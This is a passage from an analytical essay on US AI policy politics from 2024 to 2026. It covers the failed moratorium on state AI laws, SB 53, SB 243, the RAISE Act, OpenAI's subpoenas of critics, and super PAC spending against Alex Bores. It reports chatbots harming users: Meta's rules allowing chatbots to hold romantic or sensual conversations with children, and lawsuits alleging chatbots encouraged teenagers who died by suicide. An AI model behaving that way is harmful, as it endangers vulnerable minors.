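Safety advocates had lost standing mainly with Republicans. Ted Cruz, the incoming chairman of the Senate Commerce Committee, had accused their largest donor of buying policy and asked prosecutors to investigate one of their research groups. Politico's reporting contributed to this, since Cruz cited it in his letters to the Commerce Department and RAND. The advocates lost less standing with Democrats. Lofgren and Newsom rejected a bill the advocates wanted, but their stated objections were to the bill itself.

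The reports also put on the agenda the question of who pays the people who advise the government on AI. AI safety was still on the agenda almost a year after the Horizon story, when SB 1047 reached Newsom's desk. Congress had made very little progress on AI legislation of any kind.

The largest legal change was the end of Biden's order, which Trump revoked on his first day in office, 20 January 2025. The order ended because Trump won the election. Cruz had failed to overturn it in committee six months earlier, when every Democrat present voted against him, but a new president could revoke it alone. In their July 2024 platform, Republicans had promised to revoke the order on the grounds that it hindered innovation and imposed left-wing ideas. The platform did not mention RAND or Open Philanthropy. If Kamala Harris had won, the order would almost certainly have survived despite Politico's reports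 on who helped write it.

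## 2025: both parties turn on the AI industry while the White House backs it

After Donald Trump returned to office, AI companies had the support of the White House but not of the whole Republican Party. Twice in 2025, Republican governors, broadcasters and senators helped Democrats stop Congress from overriding state AI laws. In December, Trump tried to restrain those laws by executive order instead.

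### The ban on state AI laws

In 2024 Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, came up with the idea that Congress should stop states from regulating AI for some years while it wrote national rules. Ted Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing in May 2025. That month Brett Guthrie, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the House Energy and Commerce Committee, put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation into Trump's tax and spending bill. Guthrie said Jay Obernolte was instrumental in the drafting, according to Privacy Daily's *House Republican* (2025). A year earlier Obernolte had asked for more money for the government's AI Safety Institute.

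The text, which Tech Policy Press quoted, barred states from enforcing "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models", AI systems or automated decision systems, so it covered existing laws as well as new ones. The Markup (2025) reported that Guthrie's committee approved the package by 30 votes to 24 along party lines, and that legislators in 45 states had by then considered nearly 600 AI bills that year. Supporters argued that companies could not follow fifty sets of rules and that the confusion would help China. The moratorium was the top priority for Microsoft and Meta, according to Bloomberg's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump’s Tax Bill* (2025).

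A budget bill can pass the Senate with a simple majority, so Democrats could not filibuster it, but the Senate's Byrd Rule requires every provision to concern the budget. Cruz met that requirement by making the moratorium a condition for receiving federal AI and broadband grants. Axios (2025) reported that this backfired when advocacy groups warned that states with AI laws could lose their share of the whole $42 billion rural broadband programme, not just $500 million of new money for AI.

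Obernolte later claimed the moratorium had been "a messaging amendment" meant to start a conversation. He told an industry conference he was "flabbergasted" when it passed the House, according to Route Fifty's *AI moratorium was never a ‘long-term solution,’ lawmaker says* (2026). Some members had not noticed the moratorium in the 940-page bill. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the provision, and threatened to vote against the final version if it stayed.

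By then the opposition included labour unions, children's groups, 40 state attorneys general and the conservative Heritage Foundation. Seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, joined on 27 June. Many of their states had passed their own AI laws (Axios, *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill*, 2025). In their letter, Ivey, Dunleavy and colleagues (2025) said they could not support "a provision that takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

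Many conservatives also disliked the companies. AP's *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025) traced this dislike to their belief that social media firms had suppressed conservative speech during the pandemic and around elections. Thierer agreed that "the animus surrounding Big Tech" had been decisive.

The moratorium nearly survived anyway. Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, its loudest Republican critic in the Senate, spent the last weekend of June negotiating with Cruz. They agreed to shorten it to five years and to exempt laws on children's online safety and on people's images and likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that burdened AI too heavily. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the Center for Democracy and Technology had warned such a test could invite many lawsuits.

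On the morning of 30 June, Mike Davis, a conservative lawyer close to Trump, asked the broadcaster Steve Bannon for an hour of his show *War Room* to attack the compromise on the AI moratorium. Nguyen's *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium* gives the fullest account of the next 24 hours. Davis and Bannon called the moratorium an "AI amnesty" and told viewers to ring their senators. Davis says 3,000 people made 9,000 contacts. He also urged Trump's staff to keep the president quiet. Cruz said Trump had called the compromise "a terrific agreement", but Trump made no public statement that night.

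Blackburn abandoned the deal at 8pm. An hour later she filed an amendment with Maria Cantwell, a Washington Democrat, to remove the moratorium altogether. The Senate passed the amendment 99 to 1 at about 4am. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, voted to keep the moratorium.

Blackburn's office denies that Bannon changed her mind, and most of the evidence that he did comes from Bannon and Davis. She had opposed the moratorium from the start, and child-safety groups had also told her that the compromise endangered Tennessee's laws. But a lobbyist at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on severe AI risks and had reason to claim some credit for itself, told Nguyen that the two men's account was basically right.

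The margin makes the Senate look more united than it was. Blackburn, Josh Hawley and Rand Paul brought the Democrats to 50 votes, one short of a majority, and Susan Collins of Maine then provided the 51st. The other Republicans, including Cruz, had nothing to gain from publicly voting with the losing side, just as few Republican senators had wanted to defend Goldman Sachs in 2010.

The moratorium's defeat is the year's clearest case of hostility towards technology companies changing a legislative outcome. The White House, the leaders of both chambers and some of the world's richest companies wanted the moratorium, and a majority of the Senate seemed ready to pass it that Monday morning. But the hostility only had to block a law, which is much easier in Congress than passing one. It came from years of conservative resentment of these companies rather than from an exposé, and the moratorium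 gave conservatives something specific to vote against.

### Meta's rules for its chatbots

On 14 August 2025, Reuters published extracts from "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", a document of more than 200 pages in which Meta told staff and contractors what its chatbots could say. The rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta's chief ethicist and its legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, according to the Reuters report carried by Global News as *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta confirmed that the document was real, but said the passages were erroneous and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

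The Wall Street Journal had already reported that Meta's chatbots flirted with teenagers. This document made such behaviour harder to dismiss as a malfunction, because it showed that employees had considered it and written that it was acceptable. Goldman Sachs's emails had damaged the bank in a similar way.

Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened a Senate inquiry the next morning. His letter to Mark Zuckerberg, reproduced in his office's *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025), demanded every draft of the rules and the names of those who had approved them. Godoy (2025), in *U.S. Senator Hawley launches probe into Meta AI policies*, reported alarm in both parties. By the end of August, 44 state attorneys general had written to AI companies about child safety. Meta had also made what it called "interim changes", which limited teenagers to chatbots for education and creativity, according to The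 Decoder (2025). Zuckerberg declined to testify at a Senate hearing in September, according to BABL AI's *Senator Hawley Opens Probe Into Meta’s AI Policies Following Child Safety Concerns*, though Meta handed over some documents.

Four weeks after the report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) ordered seven companies to explain how they tested chatbots for harm to children. The companies were Meta, its subsidiary Instagram, Alphabet, Character Technologies, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. The commissioners voted 3 to 0 to issue the orders. The FTC (2025) used its power to conduct broad studies with no specific law enforcement purpose, so the orders did not accuse anyone of breaking the law.

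The Meta report was only one reason for this activity. Megan Garcia was suing Character Technologies over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In late August, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had killed himself, sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. These deaths probably mattered more to legislators than the Meta document, which mainly gave them a large company to question and demand papers from.

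Hawley introduced the GUARD Act on 28 October with a fellow Republican and three Democrats. The bill would ban AI companions for minors, require chatbots to disclose that they are not human, and make it a crime for companies to knowingly offer minors companions that produce sexual content. One sponsor, Katie Britt of Alabama, referred to chatbots "engaging in sensual conversations with minors", according to *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), from Senator Hawley's office. The press conference centred on bereaved parents rather than Meta's documents. Seven more senators had signed on by 10 December, bringing the total to five Republicans and seven Democrats. Neither chamber voted on the bill that year.

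California did pass a law, SB 243, but its sponsors had started work on it long before the Reuters report. State senator Steve Padilla introduced the bill in January, and the state Senate passed it 28 to 5 on 3 June. It requires companies that run companion chatbots to have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, and to remind children every three hours that they are talking to a machine. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. *First-in-the-Nation AI Chatbot Safeguards Signed into Law*, the announcement from Padilla's office, discussed Setzer and Raine at length and did not mention Meta.

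The Assembly also weakened the bill, amending it on 3 July and again on 4 September, three weeks after the Reuters report. Together the amendments narrowed its duties, exempted some products, delayed its start and removed independent audits, according to California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 243* (2025). The final bill also left out an earlier version's restriction on rewards at unpredictable intervals, a technique that keeps people using an app. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defends civil liberties online, had called the restriction an unconstitutional limit on speech.

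A trade group for technology companies then dropped its opposition to SB 243, while Tech Oversight and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, decided that the bill now contained too many concessions. They moved their support to AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering children a companion chatbot unless it was "not foreseeably capable" of harming them, CalMatters (2025) reported. On 13 October Gavin Newsom signed SB 243 and vetoed AB 1064.

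This result fits poorly with Culpepper and Lee's theory. Meta, a household name, had embarrassed itself, neither party wanted to defend it, and two bills were ready. Under these conditions, the theory predicts that legislators will choose the stricter bill or strengthen the weaker one, as Congress strengthened the car safety bill in 1966. California's legislators passed both bills, but they had weakened SB 243, and the governor vetoed the other. The Meta report changed the agenda in Washington and led Meta to change its own rules within weeks. I found little evidence that it made SB 243 stricter, though legislators might have weakened the bill further without the report and the Raine lawsuit.

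### David Sacks and Anthropic

The administration's sharpest attack that autumn was on an AI company, Anthropic. In a published speech, *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear*, its co-founder Jack Clark (2025) had argued that nobody could fully explain or predict what happens inside advanced AI systems, which he found "inherently very scary". On 14 October David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He added that the company was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy" that was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*).

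Clark called the attack "perplexing" and told Bloomberg that Anthropic was "extremely lined up" with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). A week later, Dario Amodei published a longer reply, in which he wrote that managing AI's effects on society should be "a matter of policy over politics" and listed the company's work with federal agencies (Nextgov, *Anthropic CEO defends support for AI regulations, alignment with Trump policies*, 2025). He also aligned himself with the views of Vice President JD Vance. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman defended Anthropic (Nolan, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*, 2025), but he is a major Democratic donor, so his support may not have helped the company with Republicans.

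Anthropic had the better argument about startups. California's SB 53, the state law it had most visibly supported, covers advanced AI developers but exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties. Amodei said that Anthropic had proposed an early version of this exemption and had no reason to harm startups, which were among its most important customers. One company also could not be mainly responsible for hundreds of bills in 45 states, many of them about matters such as deepfakes and hiring.

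But Amodei also confirmed in his reply that Anthropic had helped to shape a law that would govern it. A rule that exempts small companies can still favour one large company over another. SB 53 makes developers publish their safety procedures, which adds little work for companies already publishing them, such as Anthropic. Its largest American rivals had published similar documents too, so Anthropic's advantage was probably small.

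Sacks's accusation changed Anthropic's standing, but it came too late to affect SB 53, which Newsom had signed two weeks earlier. The company had opposed the moratorium in June alongside many Republicans, and by late October its chief executive was publicly assuring the administration that Anthropic shared its goals. The accusation also gave Republicans who disliked state AI laws someone to blame other than their own governors.

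### OpenAI's subpoenas

Elon Musk, who helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, was suing to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. OpenAI used the case to send subpoenas (legal demands for evidence) to organisations that had criticised it. At least seven nonprofits had received them, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025). The recipients included Encode, which had sponsored SB 1047 and supported SB 53, and the San Francisco Foundation, which had led a petition against OpenAI's restructuring.

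OpenAI said it wanted to find out whether Musk or another competitor was paying its critics. Its lawyer Ann O'Leary spoke of exposing conflicts of interest, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI alleges advocacy groups may be funded by competitors worth billions*. The Decoder also reported that Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, said Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. Kwon said it was standard for a sheriff's deputy to deliver a subpoena, and that OpenAI had not opposed SB 53, only commented on how it would fit with other standards.

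According to Krietzberg (2025) in *OpenAI’s Legal Battlefield*, Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, received two subpoenas in early August, one addressed to Encode and one to him personally. He made them public in October in a widely shared post on X. Calvin accused OpenAI of trying to intimidate critics while legislators were still debating SB 53. *OpenAI #15*, by thezvi, reprints a passage in which Calvin wrote that Encode had three full-time employees. He called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

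OpenAI had a reasonable basis for questioning Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, but much less basis for questioning the other six groups, which had taken no part in the case. Its requests also extended well beyond Musk, to information about donors and all messages mentioning Meta or Zuckerberg, according to Particle News. Tyler Johnston, who founded a small watchdog called The Midas Project, says OpenAI also wanted his communications with journalists. He, Encode and the San Francisco Foundation all denied taking Musk's money, and OpenAI did not publish evidence that they had.

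None of this proves that OpenAI meant to silence anyone. A company fighting a billionaire in court might suspect his involvement everywhere, and its lawyers might ask for too much out of habit. But even a routine subpoena is expensive for an organisation with three employees. Johnston said insurers refused to cover The Midas Project after reading about the dispute.

The subpoenas seem to have hurt OpenAI's standing with journalists and many people in the AI industry more than they hurt its critics' standing. Some OpenAI employees publicly questioned them, and Calvin became much better known. General Motors had made the same mistake with Ralph Nader, but its conduct came out while Congress was still considering a car safety bill, whereas Calvin's post appeared eleven days after Newsom signed SB 53. No legislature summoned OpenAI over the subpoenas, and later that month the attorneys general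 of California and Delaware let it restructure, with conditions.

### SB 53 and the RAISE Act

SB 53 was Scott Wiener's second attempt at a safety law, after Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and their June 2025 report favoured making companies disclose more about their models. Wiener built the new bill around that advice. It requires large developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes, report serious incidents to the state and protect whistleblowers. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025.

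New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act in June. Its sponsor in the Assembly was Alex Bores, a Democrat running for Congress. The super PAC Leading the Future had just chosen him as its first target, and a spokesman, Josh Vlasto, told Weigel that Bores was serving the effective altruism movement. "It sounds like they're searching for a boogeyman," Bores replied. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after its sponsors agreed to amend it to resemble California's law.

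Bargaining removed something important from each of the year's three main state laws.

| Law | What it requires | What bargaining removed |
|---|---|---|
| SB 243, California (companion chatbots) | Suicide-prevention procedures, reminders to children, a right to sue | Independent audits and limits on features designed to keep people using the app |
| SB 53, California (advanced AI) | Published safety plans, incident reports, whistleblower protection | Independent audits, which a draft from July would have required from 2030 |
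| RAISE Act, New York (advanced AI) | Published safety plans, incident reports within 72 hours | A ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of severe harm. The maximum fine for a first violation fell from $10 million to $1 million |

SB 53 was also much weaker than SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Companies were willing to accept laws that made them describe their safety work, but resisted letting outsiders check it or letting a state decide that a model was too dangerous to release.

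Scrutiny of AI companies helped create the demand for these laws, but no single scandal explains either SB 53 or RAISE. SB 53 passed because Wiener removed most of what Newsom had objected to in 2024. Public anger in 2025 was mainly about children, and neither law is specifically about them.

### The second attempt and Trump's order

In November, House Republican leaders considered putting preemption into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill that Congress almost always passes. Trump supported the idea. Hawley, Greene and Sanders objected within days, according to Spiegelstuff (2025), and Representative Matsui's office (2025) published a letter urging the leaders of both chambers to keep any such moratorium out of the bill. The negotiators left it out. The defence bill, unlike the budget bill, needed Democratic votes in the Senate, so this attempt was less likely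 to succeed from the start.

The White House had meanwhile prepared an executive order as another way to limit state AI laws. A draft leaked while the House was still discussing the defence bill, and Trump signed the final version on 11 December. It directed officials to identify state AI laws that burdened developers too heavily, challenge them in court and withhold some federal money from states that had them. Part of that money came from the same broadband programme that Cruz had used in June.

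After the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 to 1 and negotiators on the defence bill refused another, Trump went around Congress. Within days of the second refusal, he issued an executive order directing his officials to pursue much the same goal. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the Justice Department would have to persuade judges that each law it challenged conflicted with the Constitution or an existing federal statute. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) therefore overstates the order's legal force when it says the order "neutered" the states' ability to regulate AI. The threat of lawsuits and lost grants could still discourage states, especially poorer ones, from passing new laws.

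It did not discourage New York. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after Trump signed his order.

The order also said that states should keep authority over some subjects, including child safety, data centre infrastructure and their own purchases of AI. Obernolte praised this list and said he hoped it would reassure people that there would be "state lanes for regulation". Cruz and Blackburn had already tried to exempt child safety in June, before the Meta report, but after the report came out in August the exception would have been very hard to leave out.

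### Standing, agenda and law at the end of 2025

The president and his advisers still backed AI companies, but Republican senators could no longer assume that siding with the companies was safe. The Tech Oversight Project's *The New Political Costs of AI and Data Centers Emerge* (2026) described objections to Trump's order from the Republican governors of Texas, Florida and Arkansas. The group also published a Morning Consult poll from December in which voters favoured letting states write their own AI rules by 57% to 24%. Only 13% thought the administration's AI decisions mostly benefited families or workers. The group campaigns against the technology industry and commissioned the poll, but the result on state laws is consistent with how senators voted in July.

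The safety advocates' standing depended on the audience. Sacks treated concern about advanced AI as a sales tactic, and Vlasto used effective altruism as a label for the industry's opponents. But Republican populists could vote the same way as the advocates without liking them, and the Future of Life Institute had been on the winning side with Bannon. The governors of California and New York had also signed laws of the kind the advocates wanted.

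Congress was now mainly debating children's use of chatbots and the states' power to regulate AI. Loss of human control over AI was not a main issue there, although one of Greene's reasons for opposing the moratorium, given in a post that AP quoted, was that nobody knew what AI would be able to do within a decade. AI's effects on jobs and electricity prices were also becoming campaign issues. Weigel reported that Democrats who promised limits on AI had won across the country in November, but Democrats in general did well that month.

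Congress had passed a law against sexually explicit deepfakes, but no general AI law and none overriding state AI laws. California and New York therefore became the first to impose comprehensive duties on developers of advanced AI in the United States. In January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

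## January to August 2026: AI money in the primaries and opposition to data centres

In 2025 the AI industry twice failed to get Congress to override state laws. The 2026 midterm elections gave its donors a chance to change who sat in Congress, and a rival network raised money to stop them. The two sides spent more on one Manhattan primary than on any other race. Meanwhile, much of the public's anger was about data centres.

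### Leading the Future and Public First

Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the network that favours light national rules, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife Anna are also among its largest donors. The network has a super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans, and Axios reported that it sent each $10 million in the second quarter of 2026.

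Public First has the same structure but wants stricter rules. Its founders are Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman from Oklahoma, and Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Its Jobs and Democracy PAC supports Democrats, its Defending Our Values PAC supports Republicans, and a third committee supports both. The network's nonprofit, Public First Action, had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). In July it announced a $15 million campaign to win over conservatives, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026).

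Each side blames the other for starting the contest. Carson set up Public First to counter Leading the Future. In *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026), Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, argues that Leading the Future was itself a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws. The Senate's rejection of the moratorium on state laws is at least as likely a reason, since Leading the Future launched weeks later, in August 2025.

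In February, Anthropic (2026) announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action. It wanted the group to promote transparency rules for the most powerful models, export controls on chips, and targeted rules on biological weapons and cyberattacks. Anthropic also opposed any federal override of state laws unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. The company gave the group another $20 million in July. Anthropic said both gifts were for public education and policy work, and that Public First Action could not use them to influence any candidate's election.

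That condition limits election spending less than it seems to, because a gift that pays for a nonprofit's educational work frees its other money for elections. Public First Action supplied about three quarters of the $20.7 million that Jobs and Democracy PAC raised by the end of September, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. But Carson told Fortune (2026) that the network had raised $30 million from nongovernmental organisations before Anthropic gave anything. He described the contest as "two philosophical movements fighting it out", with wealthy supporters on both sides.

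Other companies concentrated on state races. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reports that AI super PACs had spent $55.5 million on federal races by mid-August, and that there was at least $20 million more for state races, most of it from Meta and Google.

### Making an example of Alex Bores

Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, was running for Congress in New York's 12th District, in the middle of Manhattan, to succeed Jerry Nadler, who was retiring.

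Defeating Bores was useful to Leading the Future mainly as a warning to other politicians, since it could not repeal his law and he would have been only one of 435 House members. Kovacevich told Rogelberg that the network wanted politicians to know they would become targets if they led a push for regulation without the industry's input. Public First wanted to assure politicians who led such a push that they could count on its support.

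Think Big's spending fits this description. By 1 December it had spent money on 17 Democrats, according to Transformer's *Think Big*. It supported 16 of them and opposed only Bores, spending $8.16 million of its $18.79 million against him. Some of the Democrats it supported favoured regulation. When Leading the Future endorsed Val Hoyle, Rob Menendez and Ritchie Torres in May, Axios noted that all three had said AI needed rules. Think Big targeted Bores because he had written a state law that the industry opposed.

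Think Big's early advertisements attacked Bores for having worked at Palantir, a data analysis company, and claimed he had made hundreds of thousands of dollars from technology for ICE, the immigration agency that carries out deportations. The advertisements had little to do with AI safety. City & State (2026) reported that Bores's campaign called the claims "false and defamatory". Accusing a candidate of working for ICE is damaging in a Manhattan Democratic primary, but the accusation was odd coming from this group. West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race* listed Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, among the people linked to Leading the Future.

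Bores made the attacks part of his campaign. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five advertisements in one commercial break during a June debate were about him. In the first, Think Big said that corporate interests had "bought and sold" him. In the second, a robotic voice introduced itself as "the AI super PAC funded by Trump's megadonors".

Real donors to Trump were probably a bigger liability with these voters than the fictional donors in Dowling and colleagues' experiments. Nobody measured this effect separately in the 12th District, where voters were seeing millions of dollars of other advertising.

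The attacks also brought Bores money. Chris Larsen, a cryptocurrency billionaire, pledged about $3.5 million and told Fortune that his decision "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats to make examples". Guardrails Alliance, a group of AI company employees that collects small donations, spent $285,000 on advertisements for Bores five days before the vote, according to Citation Needed's *Tech Influence Watch*. By early June, Anthropic's employees had given him $186,000 and OpenAI's employees had given him $57,500, although OpenAI's president was helping to pay for the campaign against him.

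### How much the two sides spent

Think Big spent earlier than its opponents. By 9 June, two weeks before the primary, it had reported $6.46 million in spending to the Federal Election Commission (*24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures*, 2026). Jobs and Democracy PAC had reported $3.90 million by then, but it spent at least another $9 million before the campaign ended.

News organisations published different totals for the two networks' spending on Bores. The Intercept's analysis, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), found a total of $21.3 million. Stan's figures for The Next Web add up to about $23 million, and Rogelberg's to $27 million.

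| Source | For Bores | Against Bores | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sledge, two networks | about $13.1 million, by subtraction | not given separately | $21.3 million |
| Stan, two networks | about $15 million | more than $8.1 million | about $23 million |
| Transformer, from federal filings to 1 December | $15.03 million | $8.16 million | $23.19 million |
| Rogelberg, all AI groups | $19 million | $8 million | $27 million |

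The estimates all put spending against Bores at about $8 million and differ only on spending in support of him. Rogelberg also counted spending by other groups that favour AI safety rules. Two of these, You Can Push Back and Dream NYC, had spent nearly $2.5 million by early June, according to Transformer.

The gap between Sledge's and Stan's figures is harder to explain. The filings that Transformer compiled support Stan's higher figure. But super PACs report late spending in a hurry and sometimes correct it, and the June records include several payments of identical size on the same day. Sledge may have left out genuine payments, or Transformer may have counted some twice. By any of these figures, considerably more AI money was spent supporting Bores than opposing him.

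He also faced spending unrelated to AI. Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor, was the only donor to the super PAC Stand for New York. By 8 June, it had reported to the FEC that it had spent $8.47 million supporting Micah Lasher. Rogelberg put Bloomberg's contribution at $10 million. The race became the second most expensive House primary on record, according to the Washington Examiner's *Micah Lasher wins Democratic primary to succeed Jerry Nadler*.

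### Bores's defeat

Lasher won on 23 June with 39% of the vote, and Bores came second. Leading the Future had spent $8 million to defeat Bores, so its donors could say that the strategy had worked.

But Lasher would probably have won anyway. He had once worked for Nadler, who chose him as his successor, and observers expected him to win. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) pointed out that Lasher had also co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on building data centres. At best, Leading the Future had replaced the law's sponsor with one of its co-sponsors. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either on protecting children, jobs or the environment.

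Nathan Calvin, a Bores supporter at Encode, the advocacy group OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025, told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future attacked him. Calvin said the backlash then brought Bores "within a few thousand votes of a congressional seat". Bores said on election night that the example set was "very much not the one they intended", The Information reported.

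Calvin was an ally, and his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the backlash. Little-known candidates often start in single digits and rise as voters learn who they are. Bores also had at least $13 million of supportive advertising from Public First's network, which would have helped him even if nobody had resented the attacks. The campaigns' own research was also inconclusive. In March each network gave Transformer a poll showing that its ads were working, with starkly different results, according to Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI’s high-stakes midterm race*.

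It matters more whether the race frightened other politicians, because that was the purpose of the spending against Bores. Legislators could see from it that sponsoring an AI safety bill can attract $8 million of hostile advertising, but also $15 million or more of support. That is a much weaker deterrent than Fairshake created in 2024, when no comparable network spent money to support Sherrod Brown. Public First Action raised $20 million in the ten days to 30 June, a period that included Bores's defeat, and said that donors were reacting to the attacks on candidates like him.

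Results in Utah the same day also suggest that the threat was limited. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, won his race for the state Senate after campaigning against AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money. The White House had pressed him earlier in the year to drop an AI transparency bill.

In both states, though, AI was only one of the issues voters considered. Rogelberg found that AI donors had received very little for their money across 35 elections by late June. Most of their candidates were incumbents, who usually win regardless of who supports them. After the primaries, the networks spent much less on competitive races.

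### A turn in public opinion

Americans had become more hostile to AI before most of this advertising appeared. The share with negative views of AI rose from 34% to just over 50% in three years of YouGov polling, according to Axios' *An AI hate wave is here*. Several polls in the first half of 2026 used different questions to measure attitudes to AI.

| Poll | People asked | Result |
|---|---|---|
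| NBC News, March | Registered voters | 57% believed the risks of AI outweighed its benefits, and 34% believed the opposite |
| Economist/YouGov, spring | Americans | Over 70% said AI was advancing too quickly, including 68% of Republicans and 77% of Democrats |
| Fox News, March | Americans | 6% felt AI was moving too slowly |
| Gallup | Ages 14 to 29 | 18% felt hopeful about AI |
| Blue Rose Research | More than 6,000 respondents | AI rose further in importance than any other issue, but still ranked 29th of 39 |

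The small difference between the parties is unusual in American politics, and Culpepper and Lee's theory predicts that anger is most useful to reformers under these conditions. The change also seems to have happened gradually rather than after one scandal. People were worried about jobs, electricity bills and the wealth of a few owners, and each new product or data centre reminded them of these concerns.

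The Blue Rose result is the best reason for caution, because if 28 other issues matter more to voters, few will choose a representative based on his or her position on AI. Respondents also give up nothing by saying that AI is moving too quickly, and that answer is compatible with almost any policy, from a ban on chatbots for children to a tax on data centres. Kovacevich told Rogelberg he was not convinced that AI was a top priority for voters. Cooper Teboe, a Democratic strategist, took the opposite view after the Bores race, telling The Information that AI had become "a litmus test" for candidates.

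Hostility to AI is not universal. Stanford figures cited by Axios show that 59% of people surveyed worldwide in 2025 expected AI to do more good than harm, up from 55% a year earlier.

### Local campaigns against data centres

Residents who had no say over AI models could often influence whether a data centre was built. A developer usually needs land, water, electricity and a permit, and a county board or town council can refuse at least one of these. Opponents need to persuade only a majority of a small board whose members live nearby, while a federal bill usually needs 60 votes in the Senate.

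Local opposition blocked or delayed 75 data centre projects worth $130 billion in the first three months of 2026, according to Data Center Watch figures cited in Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* (2026). That was about as many projects as in all of 2025. The total includes delayed projects, some of which will be built. But another tracker, Heatmap Pro, counted a record number of cancellations that quarter.

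These campaigns affected the companies directly. Morgan Stanley's analysts called public pushback "a binding constraint" on the industry, and the investment bank Jefferies told clients that the setbacks were reducing investors' confidence. Sinclair's readers had put similar pressure on the meatpackers by refusing to buy beef. Computing power is one of the things AI companies need most, so a council that refuses a building permit may harm them more than a state law that requires them to publish a safety plan.

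Brookings interprets opposition to data centres as a proxy for broader fears about AI, especially about jobs. That is probably part of the explanation, because disputes increased along with general hostility to AI. But many people would object to a huge industrial building near their home whatever it was for. In Utah, opponents of the proposed Stratos data centre complained mainly about its size and water use. A campaign over water may end if the developer finds another source, and it gives legislators no particular reason to require tests for dangerous AI models.

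Candidates who opposed data centres did not always win. Karianne Lisonbee, a Utah state legislator, made the Stratos data centre project a central issue in her campaign against Representative Blake Moore, but Moore won. He did not oppose the project. He stressed that data centres were important to national security and said that local communities should have a say over water and other resources.

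### From Bernie Sanders to Steve Bannon

Bernie Sanders, the socialist senator from Vermont, began pushing for a halt to data centre construction in March 2026. Steve Bannon, whose broadcasts helped defeat the moratorium on state AI laws in 2025, signed a public statement that October calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agreed it was safe and the public supported it. They disagree about most things, but both distrust the billionaires who own the leading AI companies.

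Senators from both parties made the same complaint. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, warned of a "concentration of capital, information, and political power without precedent in the American experience". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, said that big technology companies had too much power over the economy, society and democracy. Anger at concentrated power can unite a coalition to block a proposal, as it did in July 2025. It is less helpful for writing a law, because Warren would mostly give the power to federal regulators, whom many of Bannon's listeners also distrust.

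Republicans were divided between a White House that wanted rapid growth and state politicians who had to answer to residents. David Sacks backed a new group, Innovation Council Action, which planned to score members of Congress on their support for Trump's AI agenda and use the scores to decide whom to help, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). A Republican like Fiefia could therefore expect his own party's president to oppose him for a position that most Republican voters shared.

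The Democrats' division was less visible. Sanders and Lasher wanted to stop data centre construction, while Torres, Menendez and others accepted Leading the Future's endorsement and called for regulation in general terms. Because Democrats controlled neither chamber, their leaders did not yet have to choose between the two groups.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

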